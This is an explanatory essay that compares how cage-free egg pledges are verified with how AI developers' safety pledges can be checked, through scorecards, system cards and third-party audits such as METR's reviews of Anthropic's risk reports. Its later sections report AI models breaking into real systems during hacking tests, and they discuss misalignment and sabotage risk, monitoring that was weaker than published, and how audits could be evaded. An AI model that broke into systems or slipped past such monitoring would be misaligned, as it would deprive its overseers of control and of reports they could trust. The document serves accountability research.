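EggTrack is stricter about where the evidence appears, but not about whether anyone has checked it. It uses only data that companies disclose publicly. According to Compassion in World Farming's *EggTrack 2022 Report* (2022), the charity listed a company as "Not Reporting" if it shared its progress figure only in private or if its latest figure was more than two years old. To earn the "100% Cage-Free" badge, a company had to report publicly that every type of egg in its supply chain came from cage-free hens. Readers can therefore look up the source of any rating, but a company that privately showed the charity its ledgers could get a worse rating than one that only posted "100%"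 on its website.

Campaigners try to get more information than companies publish. Faunalytics' *2025 Cage-Free Deadline Looms For U.S. Restaurants* summarises a report on American restaurants for which researchers tried to contact every company months before publication. Many never replied, and all the data came from the companies' own public reports.

Some ratings reward reporting more than progress. The Open Wing Alliance's *Fair and Fowl* (2024) sorted companies with global pledges into "Early Birds", which had published a global progress figure, and "Bad Eggs", which had not. A company could become an Early Bird by reporting 5%. The same report praised Unilever for "working proactively" in Asia, where its latest figure is 7%. Unilever has since said it will end its pledge to reach 100% worldwide. This approach makes sense if the aim is to get companies to publish figures, but readers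 could easily mistake the rating for a judgement on how the hens live.

Leaving out companies that don't report also distorts averages. In 2022, EggTrack covered 58 companies with global pledges. Only 34 reported progress, and they averaged 63% cage-free. The average for all 58 would have been 37% if the other 24 had bought no cage-free eggs, and 78% if they had bought only cage-free eggs. The true figure was probably closer to 37%, since a company that had gone fully cage-free would have good reason to announce it. Bollard and Buckland count silent supermarkets as zero, which is harsh but a better guess than leaving them out.

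### Why one tracker finds 64% and another 48%

As of February 2026, companies had fulfilled 64% of the cage-free pledges due in 2025 or earlier, according to Chicken Watch. The latest EggTrack report puts the rate for pledges due in 2025 at 48%, or 198 out of 415, according to Foodservice Footprint and British Baker. The two rates cover different sets of pledges, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that either tracker made a mistake.

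| | Chicken Watch | EggTrack |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 64% fulfilled | 48% fulfilled |
| Deadlines counted | 2025 and all earlier years | 2025 only |
| Companies | Pledges from companies worldwide, large and small | Companies chosen for size, egg use, influence and deadline |
| Evidence accepted | Public statements, suppliers' confirmation, audits | Public statements only |

Deadlines alone could explain the whole gap between Chicken Watch's 64% and EggTrack's figure. The Open Wing Alliance found that companies had fulfilled 92% of pledges due in 2024 or earlier by July 2025. Chicken Watch's 64% combines those older pledges with the ones due in 2025. If there are two pledges due in 2025 for every older one, the fulfilment rate for the 2025 pledges must be about 50%, which is very close to EggTrack's figure. If the two groups are equal in size, the 2025 rate is only about 36%, which is lower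 than EggTrack's.

The choice of companies can also affect the rate a tracker reports. EggTrack picks businesses partly for their size and the number of eggs they use. A multinational with hotels in forty countries may find it harder to reach 100% than a chain of cafés in one city, so a sample of large companies could have a lower rate even if both trackers judged every company the same way. EggTrack also treats pledges for different regions separately, so it can count several from one business.

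The two trackers also differ in the evidence they accept. If a company has finished its transition but told only its supplier and a campaign group, Chicken Watch could count the pledge as fulfilled, but EggTrack could not. The published figures don't show how many companies are in this position.

Both trackers use a strict threshold. British Baker reports that 29% of the missed pledges in EggTrack's 2025 group, or about 63 pledges, had reached at least 75% cage-free. Adding them to the 198 fulfilled pledges would raise the rate from 48% to 63%. The new rate is close to Chicken Watch's figure only by coincidence, but the increase shows how much the rate depends on how success is defined. The strict count suits a binary pledge, but a reader who wants to know how many hens are out of cages also needs the partial figures.

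Different cut-off dates can also make yearly comparisons misleading. *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (Betts, 2025) compared the 92% with 89% a year earlier. A commenter pointed out that the earlier count stopped in April and the later one in July, which gave companies three extra months to catch up. Betts replied that the team had published late because it had prioritized a large egg investigation, and that an April cut-off would also have shown a rise. The commenter also suggested counting only pledges fulfilled by the deadline, whereas the 92% includes those fulfilled late.

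### Pledges, eggs and hens

The same commenter made the more important point that a count of pledges gives a small café chain the same weight as a giant supermarket. Suppose ten companies pledge to go cage-free. Nine are small, buy 30 million eggs a year in total and go completely cage-free. The tenth is a supermarket chain that buys 70 million eggs a year, all from caged hens. A tracker would correctly report that companies had fulfilled 90% of the pledges, although only 30% of the eggs were cage-free.

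Now suppose the supermarket switches 60% of its eggs. The tracker's figure stays at 90%, because the supermarket has still broken its pledge, but the share of cage-free eggs rises from 30% to 72%. The number of fulfilled pledges is a *proxy*, an easily measured stand-in for what people care about, and it can overstate or understate the share of eggs that are cage-free. Very large American buyers did fall short, including Kroger, which missed its 2025 pledge according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. So the American figures in particular need a check that weights each company by the number of eggs it uses.

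National flock data come closest. Faunalytics cites a researcher's estimate that 75% of American hens would have had to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to meet all their pledges, and it puts the actual share at 46%, up from 6% in 2015. Newer figures are slightly higher. USDA (2026), the US Department of Agriculture, counted about 21.9 million organic and 126.9 million other cage-free hens on 1 July 2026. USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) gives 312 million hens laying table eggs on the same date, which makes the cage-free share about 48%. (The department's total of 377 million layers also includes hens that lay eggs for hatching. Dividing by that number would give a misleading 39%.)

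If the 75% estimate is about right, the country was still around 85 million cage-free hens short in July 2026, half a year after the deadline. This shortfall is strong evidence that companies had not kept all their pledges, and it doesn't depend on what any company says about its own purchases.

Flock data can't show which companies fell short, because any of them could be buying a given cage-free hen's eggs. The 75% estimate also depends on which pledges the researcher counted and on how many eggs the pledging companies buy, which most of them don't publish. If companies have withdrawn pledges since then, the remaining pledges require fewer hens. The growth from 6% to 48% doesn't show that pledges caused the change either, because ten states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of caged eggs.

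The flock share also combines eggs sold whole with eggs used in products such as mayonnaise and cakes. USDA (2026) counts the eggs that processors break under federal inspection. In the five weeks to 2 May 2026, 37% of those eggs were cage-free, a lower share than in the flock as a whole. If most food manufacturers reported that they had reached 100%, this figure would be a good reason to ask for their purchase records.

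Imports can weaken the check in other places. Around nine in ten eggs and egg products imported into the European Union come from caged hens, according to Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026). The value of these imports rose from about €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025. If a European biscuit maker uses dried egg from caged hens abroad, European flock data don't include those hens, so the data could make its industry look better than it is.

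Even official statistics can depend on businesses' own reports. According to Our World in Data, British figures for eggs by housing type come from a voluntary government survey of 27 packing stations that handle about 75% of the eggs packed in the country. But the packers have less reason to distort their answers than a company defending its pledge, because nobody rates them on the result.

Equipment sales are another independent source of evidence. Open Philanthropy's account of the campaigns describes a visit to the world's largest poultry trade show, in Atlanta, where almost every maker of hen housing said it had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. This supports the view that the industry's shift is real, because farmers who expected demand for caged eggs to return would probably be buying new cages. However, the evidence is only what sellers said at a trade show, and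 it doesn't cover cages already in use.

### Credits for eggs bought elsewhere

Some companies fill the remaining gap with purchased credits. Global Food Partners, a consultancy, created a scheme called Impact Incentives for countries where cage-free eggs are scarce. A company pays to support cage-free production by farmers there, but may still buy eggs from caged hens for its own kitchens. Similarly, buyers of renewable energy certificates pay for wind power but use whatever electricity the grid delivers.

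The Open Wing Alliance accepts credits as a way to honour a pledge where ordinary sourcing is unavailable. The Humane League, an animal charity, reports that in 2024 the caterer Compass Group became the first company to say publicly that it would use them, and that its rival Aramark soon followed. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) announced that Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops and restaurants in airports and stations, had reached 100% cage-free worldwide. In Asia, the company physically sourced 62% of its eggs as cage-free and covered the rest with credits, so more than a third of its eggs there still came from outside the cage-free supply.

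Whether buying credits fulfils a pledge depends on what the company promised. Credits count if the pledge allowed them from the start, but not if the company promised to source only cage-free eggs, because some of its customers are still eating caged eggs. The hens may do equally well either way, if the credits lead farmers to keep more hens out of cages than they otherwise would. A checker would need evidence that the farm exists and is cage-free, that nobody sold the same credit twice, and that no other company counts the same eggs toward its own pledge. It would be harder to show that the farmer would not have gone cage-free without the money.

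The campaigners who accept credits also run the tracker and announce the victories, so they have some interest in a generous definition. But they published Lagardère's breakdown, so readers who disagree with the definition can make their own count. Under a literal reading of "100% cage-free eggs", Lagardère's figure for Asia is 62%. Every company that uses credits should report its physical purchases and its credits separately for each region.

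## Checking an AI safety claim from public evidence

Someone who doubts a cage-free claim can check a few sources that don't come from the company, such as government flock counts or the stamp on an egg. Most of the public evidence about an AI developer's safety work comes from the developer itself, in safety frameworks, research papers, blog posts and *system cards*. System cards, which some companies call model cards, describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

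Outsiders have one independent source of evidence, the released model. Anyone can ask it for help with something dangerous and see whether it refuses, and several research groups run standard tests of this. Like an ultraviolet test on an egg, such a test needs no help from the company but reveals only a few things. It can't show which tests the developer ran before release or which employees can copy the model's weights.

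### Whether a document exists and whether it is any good

An *existence check* is finding out whether the company published a system card, and when. Anyone with a web browser can do this by comparing the date the card was published with the date it was due. A *content check* is judging whether the testing described in the card was adequate, which takes expertise and usually evidence that the card leaves out. Suppose a company reports in its card that a model gave no useful help to people planning a biological attack. A reader would want to know how many people took part in the trial, how long they had, and whether the testers used a version of the model without its usual refusals, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may be able to answer it once the refusals are removed.

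Most public disputes have been about whether a promised document exists. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model had no system card. Critics said this broke pledges Google had made to the White House and at an international summit. Google could hardly argue that Gemini was too weak to fall under the White House pledge, because it was advertising that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Google later published a card, and because the pledge set no deadline, it could argue that it had kept the pledge. But a late card doesn't help people who relied on the model before the card came out.

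OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same April, also without a card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. OpenAI had a reasonable case because the White House pledge covers only models that are more powerful overall, though GPT-4.1 did beat some rivals at programming. But OpenAI itself decided that the pledge didn't cover GPT-4.1, and outsiders could check that decision only by comparing benchmark scores.

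In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing. It did not answer questions from Fortune (2025) about whether a system card existed or would follow. xAI had never signed the 2023 White House pledges, so the relevant promise was in its own safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that the framework promised to share evaluation results. They also note that a draft had set specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

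In September 2026, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken a promise to publish risk assessments, including for "loss of control", in the case of its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the accusation, which also raises a legal question. Anyone can look for the missing assessments, but it is harder to rule out that OpenAI covered the same risks in a document with another name.

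A company can pass an existence check and still leave its critics unhappy. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that its nonprofit foundation would, within a year, add one director who did not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", because only two of the foundation's eleven directors are not also on the company's board. It may be right that two is too few, but OpenAI did add the one director it had promised.

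### Thirty questions about the White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to use public evidence to check all eight of the 2023 White House pledges. They scored sixteen companies: the fifteen that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

They first split each pledge into two to seven yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, taken from the pledge's own words. This produced thirty questions. For example, the pledge on securing model weights became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

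Wang and colleagues then gathered what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so that each company controlled its own score. They read the main documents first and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. For questions about a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model.

Two of the authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because about half the answers were "yes" and two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the pledges' vague wording, which left them to decide, for instance, what counts as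 "protecting children".

A company scored a point only if its published documents showed that it had done what the question asked. It scored zero if the documents did not show this or if the authors found none.

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. The published paper gives the average as 53.3% in its results section and 54% in its abstract, while the journal's web page gives 52%.

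The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The published paper also gives this average as 22.9%. Palantir seems to account for the difference. The text lists it among the zeros, but the score table in the longer version by Wang and colleagues gives it all three points. Counting those points raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero, but weight security still ranks last.

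Some of the points were easy to earn. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. All sixteen also got credit for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the authors note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point therefore shows that a company took some step toward its pledge, but not that the step was large enough.

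Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The scores don't show whether the members do more about safety or just publish more about it.

### Three ways to count silence

The question about insider threats shows how much a company's score can depend on how scorers treat missing information. Of the first seven companies in alphabetical order, from Adobe to IBM, only Anthropic got the point, because its framework mentions an insider risk programme. Wang and colleagues gave the other six zero, but their published reasons include no evidence that any of these companies lacked such a programme. They found nothing relevant for Adobe, Apple or Cohere, and nothing specific to the flagship models of Amazon or Google. IBM sells related services to its clients but doesn't clearly state that it uses them to protect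 its own models.

A checker could count the six silent companies as failures, treat them as unknown, or leave them out. The same choice affects a company's total. Adobe scored 11 points out of 30. Of its 19 zeros, 10 were for questions on which no relevant evidence was found, and 9 were for questions on which the evidence fell short.

| Treatment of silence | Insider threats, seven companies | Adobe, all thirty questions |
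|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 1 of 7, or 14% | 11 of 30, or 37% |
| Treat it as unknown | Between 14% and 100% | Between 37% and 70% |
| Leave it out | 1 of 1, or 100% | 11 of 20, or 55% |

Leaving undisclosed items out of the score is the worst of these rules, because a company could get a perfect score by publishing only one flattering fact. Counting them as failures gives companies a reason to publish, but treats a careful, secretive company like a careless one. Treating them as unknown is the most accurate, but the resulting range of scores may be too wide to be very useful.

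How to count a company's silence depends on what the company promised. Silence is a failure if it promised to publish something, but leaves the matter open if it promised to do something internally. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight White House pledges, the one on public reporting, committed companies to publishing information about their conduct. Three of Adobe's ten silences fall under that pledge. Counting those three as failures and the other seven as unknown gives Adobe a range of 37% to 60%. A tracker could publish that range or mark the seven as "not reported", much as EggTrack does for companies that disclose no recent figure.

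Questions that don't apply to a company raise a similar problem. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for watermarking (marking sounds and images as AI-generated) to companies whose flagship models produce neither. Without the four watermarking questions, Anthropic's score falls from 80% to 77% and Cohere's from 43% to 35%.

The authors published a reason for every score, so readers can redo these sums and challenge individual scores. Apple, for example, scored zero on reporting safety evaluations, although the stated reason is that it does report them, including how its model responds to hostile prompts. The authors may have considered those evaluations too narrow, since they gave Cohere a zero for leaving out severe risks, but they don't say this about Apple.

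### Disclosure and conduct

The main objection to scores of this kind is that they measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. A developer with excellent security might publish nothing about it, because describing its defences could help a thief. Another company could earn the insider-threat point by describing a programme that has one part-time employee and has never caught anyone.

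Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could undermine it, but argue that companies could disclose more than they do without weakening it. They point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three questions about weights. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had an insider risk programme without giving details that would help someone evade it. A company could also publish the date its programme began and the name of an outside firm that had examined it, since a thief would learn very little from either.

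The reply is convincing for existence checks. Secrecy can justify withholding the details of a security programme, but it rarely justifies refusing to confirm that the programme exists. The reply doesn't help much with content checks, because the details that would show whether a programme works are often the ones worth hiding. Someone with access to the company's systems would have to examine those details.

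The average of 53% means that for nearly half of the questions, the companies gave the public too little evidence to conclude that they had kept their promises, not that they broke 47% of them. That is still a serious finding, because the White House presented the pledges as a way to earn public trust.

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments collecting such pledges have each one specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion. They also want pledges to fit the company, since some signatories that promised to guard model weights hardly develop models. Finally, they want companies to report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing.

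The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its pledges beside the actions it has taken. Such a page saves a checker a lot of searching, but the checker still has to read the evidence. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its pledge to share information with governments and other companies. The researchers disagreed because they counted only information shared beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

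### Why the scorecards disagree

Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, and several other groups have graded AI companies since. Their results differ partly because they grade different things.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest assessment of AI companies' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, from safety frameworks to the treatment of whistleblowers. Its staff collected the evidence, and seven outside experts gave grades from A to F, each choosing how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

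SaferAI, another nonprofit, grades only the text of safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would still score only 51%. The graders gave fewer marks for "may consider" than for "will", so the score partly measures how easily an outsider could tell that a company had broken a commitment.

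The Midas Project's Seoul tracker also takes conduct into account where there is evidence of it. Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them one opinionated take. In its press release, which appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

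Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on how open they are, including about how they build their models. For the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six, including Anthropic and xAI, whose reports the Stanford team had to write.

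| Scorecard | What it grades | Who grades | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Eight White House pledges | The authors | Companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in general | Seven outside experts | Public sources up to 3 June 2026, and a survey that five of nine companies answered |
| SaferAI | Text of safety frameworks | Its own researchers | The frameworks alone |
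| The Midas Project | Frameworks promised at Seoul | The group itself | The frameworks, and conduct where known |
| Stanford CRFM | Transparency | The Stanford team | Reports by seven companies, and by the team for six others |

The two nonprofits rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-, even though that part of the institute's index used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. These gaps are too small to matter much, but AI Lab Watch, an older tracker that also counts things like safety research, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit promises, while DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company can therefore do well on safety research and badly on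 making promises that others can check.

OpenAI's results vary even more. It came first on the White House pledges, but among the six companies Stanford has scored every year, it fell from second in 2023 to second-to-last in 2025. Meta fell from first to last, and its score dropped from 60 to 31 after it released Llama 4 without a technical report. But in the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth. All these results could be accurate, because a company can improve its safety framework while telling the public less about how it builds its models.

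A score also depends on which version of a company's policy was graded. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic applies to the May 2025 framework, which still contained the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute took Anthropic's change into account in its own index, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. A scorecard that grades only the current text can mark a company down for a weaker promise, but someone has to compare the versions to see that the company used to promise more.

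Asking companies questions produces evidence that their publications leave out. The institute sent each company 35 questions, including whether outside testers had financial ties to it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, though xAI had answered for every earlier edition. The institute can't verify the answers, and it assumes that official reports are truthful. It also says it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights because they disclose so little about it.

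The index also covers matters other than pledges and safety, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could keep all its pledges and still do badly on both indicators.

Graders can also have conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and then ranked the company third of twelve. It disclosed this and published its reasoning for every score, so a sceptic can check whether G42 got favourable treatment. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and some of its experts' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, which makes a suspicious grade harder to investigate.

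The scorecard's overall grades are of little use for checking whether a company kept a particular pledge. The evidence behind them is much more useful, because it often includes the relevant document, its date and a quotation. A checker can start with that evidence and judge it against the pledge's own wording instead of the scorecard's criteria.

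## What outside auditors can establish inside an AI company

Anthropic runs filters on its models' conversations to stop anyone from getting help with a biological weapon. It released the first models with these filters in May 2025. For the next eleven months, the filters did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders had no way of noticing the gap and learned of it when Anthropic disclosed it in an August 2026 report on the risks from its models.

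An auditor with access to the company's logs could have found the gap much earlier, if they had thought to sample contractors as well as customers. The contractors produced roughly 400,000 of these conversations a day, so even a small random sample of their traffic would probably have included some with no record of a filter. Whether the gap broke a pledge depends on whether Anthropic had promised to run the filters for everyone or only for the public.

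Preparing for an outside check can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August its staff were assembling transcripts for METR, a research organisation, when they noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth case, which Anthropic might not have found without METR's involvement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious.

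Inside access can also show how close a company thinks it is to a threshold. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but few readers would have realized how close to two it was.

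A small difference in judgment can decide whether a conditional pledge takes effect. After reviewing the private version of Anthropic's risk report and other internal data, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for that risk.

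### A proposal for auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for this kind of checking. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party with secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security. The auditor also compares the developer's conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing.

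The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It calls for auditing the whole company, because even an unreleased model can do damage, for example when employees use it for internal research or a thief copies it. An auditor who tested only the public product would miss both risks. The White House accord sets a December deadline for hiring an auditor but lets each company choose a much narrower audit.

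Depending on the audit, the auditor might need to interview staff and see the model's internal workings, training records, how computing power is allocated, and minutes of decisions. To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could show some documents only to certain members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This is riskier for the auditor, who would have to trust both the summary and whoever chose the documents for it.

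AI audits also go out of date faster than farm audits. A barn without cages in March will almost certainly have none in June, but an AI developer may have changed its model or its filters by then. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

The proposal also includes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The table applies them to the White House pledge to limit access to model weights. Its sample statements are illustrations, not quotations from the proposal.

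| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor might be able to say | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | "The policy and records we received are consistent with the pledge" | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public material and less of the company's word | "We checked the access records ourselves, interviewed staff and found no unnecessary access" | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
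| AAL-3 | Few assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | "We looked for ways around the controls throughout the company and found none" | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | "The company is not hiding a significant breach from us" | Not yet feasible |

Until the highest level becomes feasible, a determined company could deceive its auditor. After its first review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its own practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them. The lower levels are still useful because many broken pledges come from neglect or confusion, and an honest company will often show an auditor the records that reveal the failure.

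### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed two Anthropic risk reports using information that Anthropic did not publish. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, received written answers and interviewed staff. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

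In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on AI automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR took them into account in a second review.

The October 2026 review was based on less access than some earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) was low. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February.

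The claim rests on a series of judgements about likelihood. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly. It also argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive kinds. A reviewer can assess whether the evidence supports each judgement, but can't confirm any of them by checking a log.

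METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. However, the reviewers agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If a model is harmless only because it lacks ability, a more capable successor may not be harmless. A reader who saw only the "low" rating might have assumed that the safeguards were the main reason for it.

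Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the report's conclusion but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. This criticism is serious because a finding of low risk tells us very little if Anthropic's methods would have produced it for a dangerous model too. METR's agreement therefore depends more on its own view of what the models could do than on Anthropic's attempt to show that they were aligned.

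The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public can't examine the examples, so it has to take METR's word for what they show, but it now knows that a reviewer who saw them thought the published account of the monitoring was too flattering.

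### Who decides what the public learns

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Even so, a veto right can distort the public record, because the public never sees the reviews that a company blocks.

Anthropic has since changed its terms, announcing on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff would get company computers, office space and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

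Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, because it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier that year, states that its conclusions did not depend on anything important that the companies had redacted, except where noted.

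An auditor with deeper access may publish conclusions that outsiders find harder to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues against settling for this. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Rival developers could also learn from the details of each other's safety work. Cotra doubts that "verifying" is the right word for much of this work, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove.

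Anthropic has a serious reason to redact, since publishing methods for faster AI research could make the danger worse. That reason supports withholding the methods from rivals, but not from every other auditor. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could examine the redacted evidence and report whether METR's conclusions followed from it.

Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute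 this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reasons to punish a careless disclosure, even one made to an evaluator. But the three researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. An auditor has to take that possibility seriously whichever account is true, because staff who don't know what they may say will tend to say less. An audit agreement could reduce the problem by stating in writing which subjects employees may discuss with the auditor. This would add to any protection they have under whistleblower law.

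The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests some models before release, through voluntary arrangements with developers. Government testers don't depend on developers for income, and they may know things about weapons that a private auditor doesn't. But Brundage and colleagues point out that the contracts that give outside assessors private access are rarely public. If a government tests under an unpublished framework, outsiders may learn that the test took place but not what it covered or what would have counted as failing.

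### Choosing and paying the auditor

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company to verify that it kept to its safety practices and commitments. He compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can take away any authority METR has.

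METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. The October review, which published harsh findings while Anthropic held a veto, is some evidence that METR can still be critical. But METR lacks the authority of government bank supervisors, whom a bank can't send away, because Anthropic could withdraw METR's passes.

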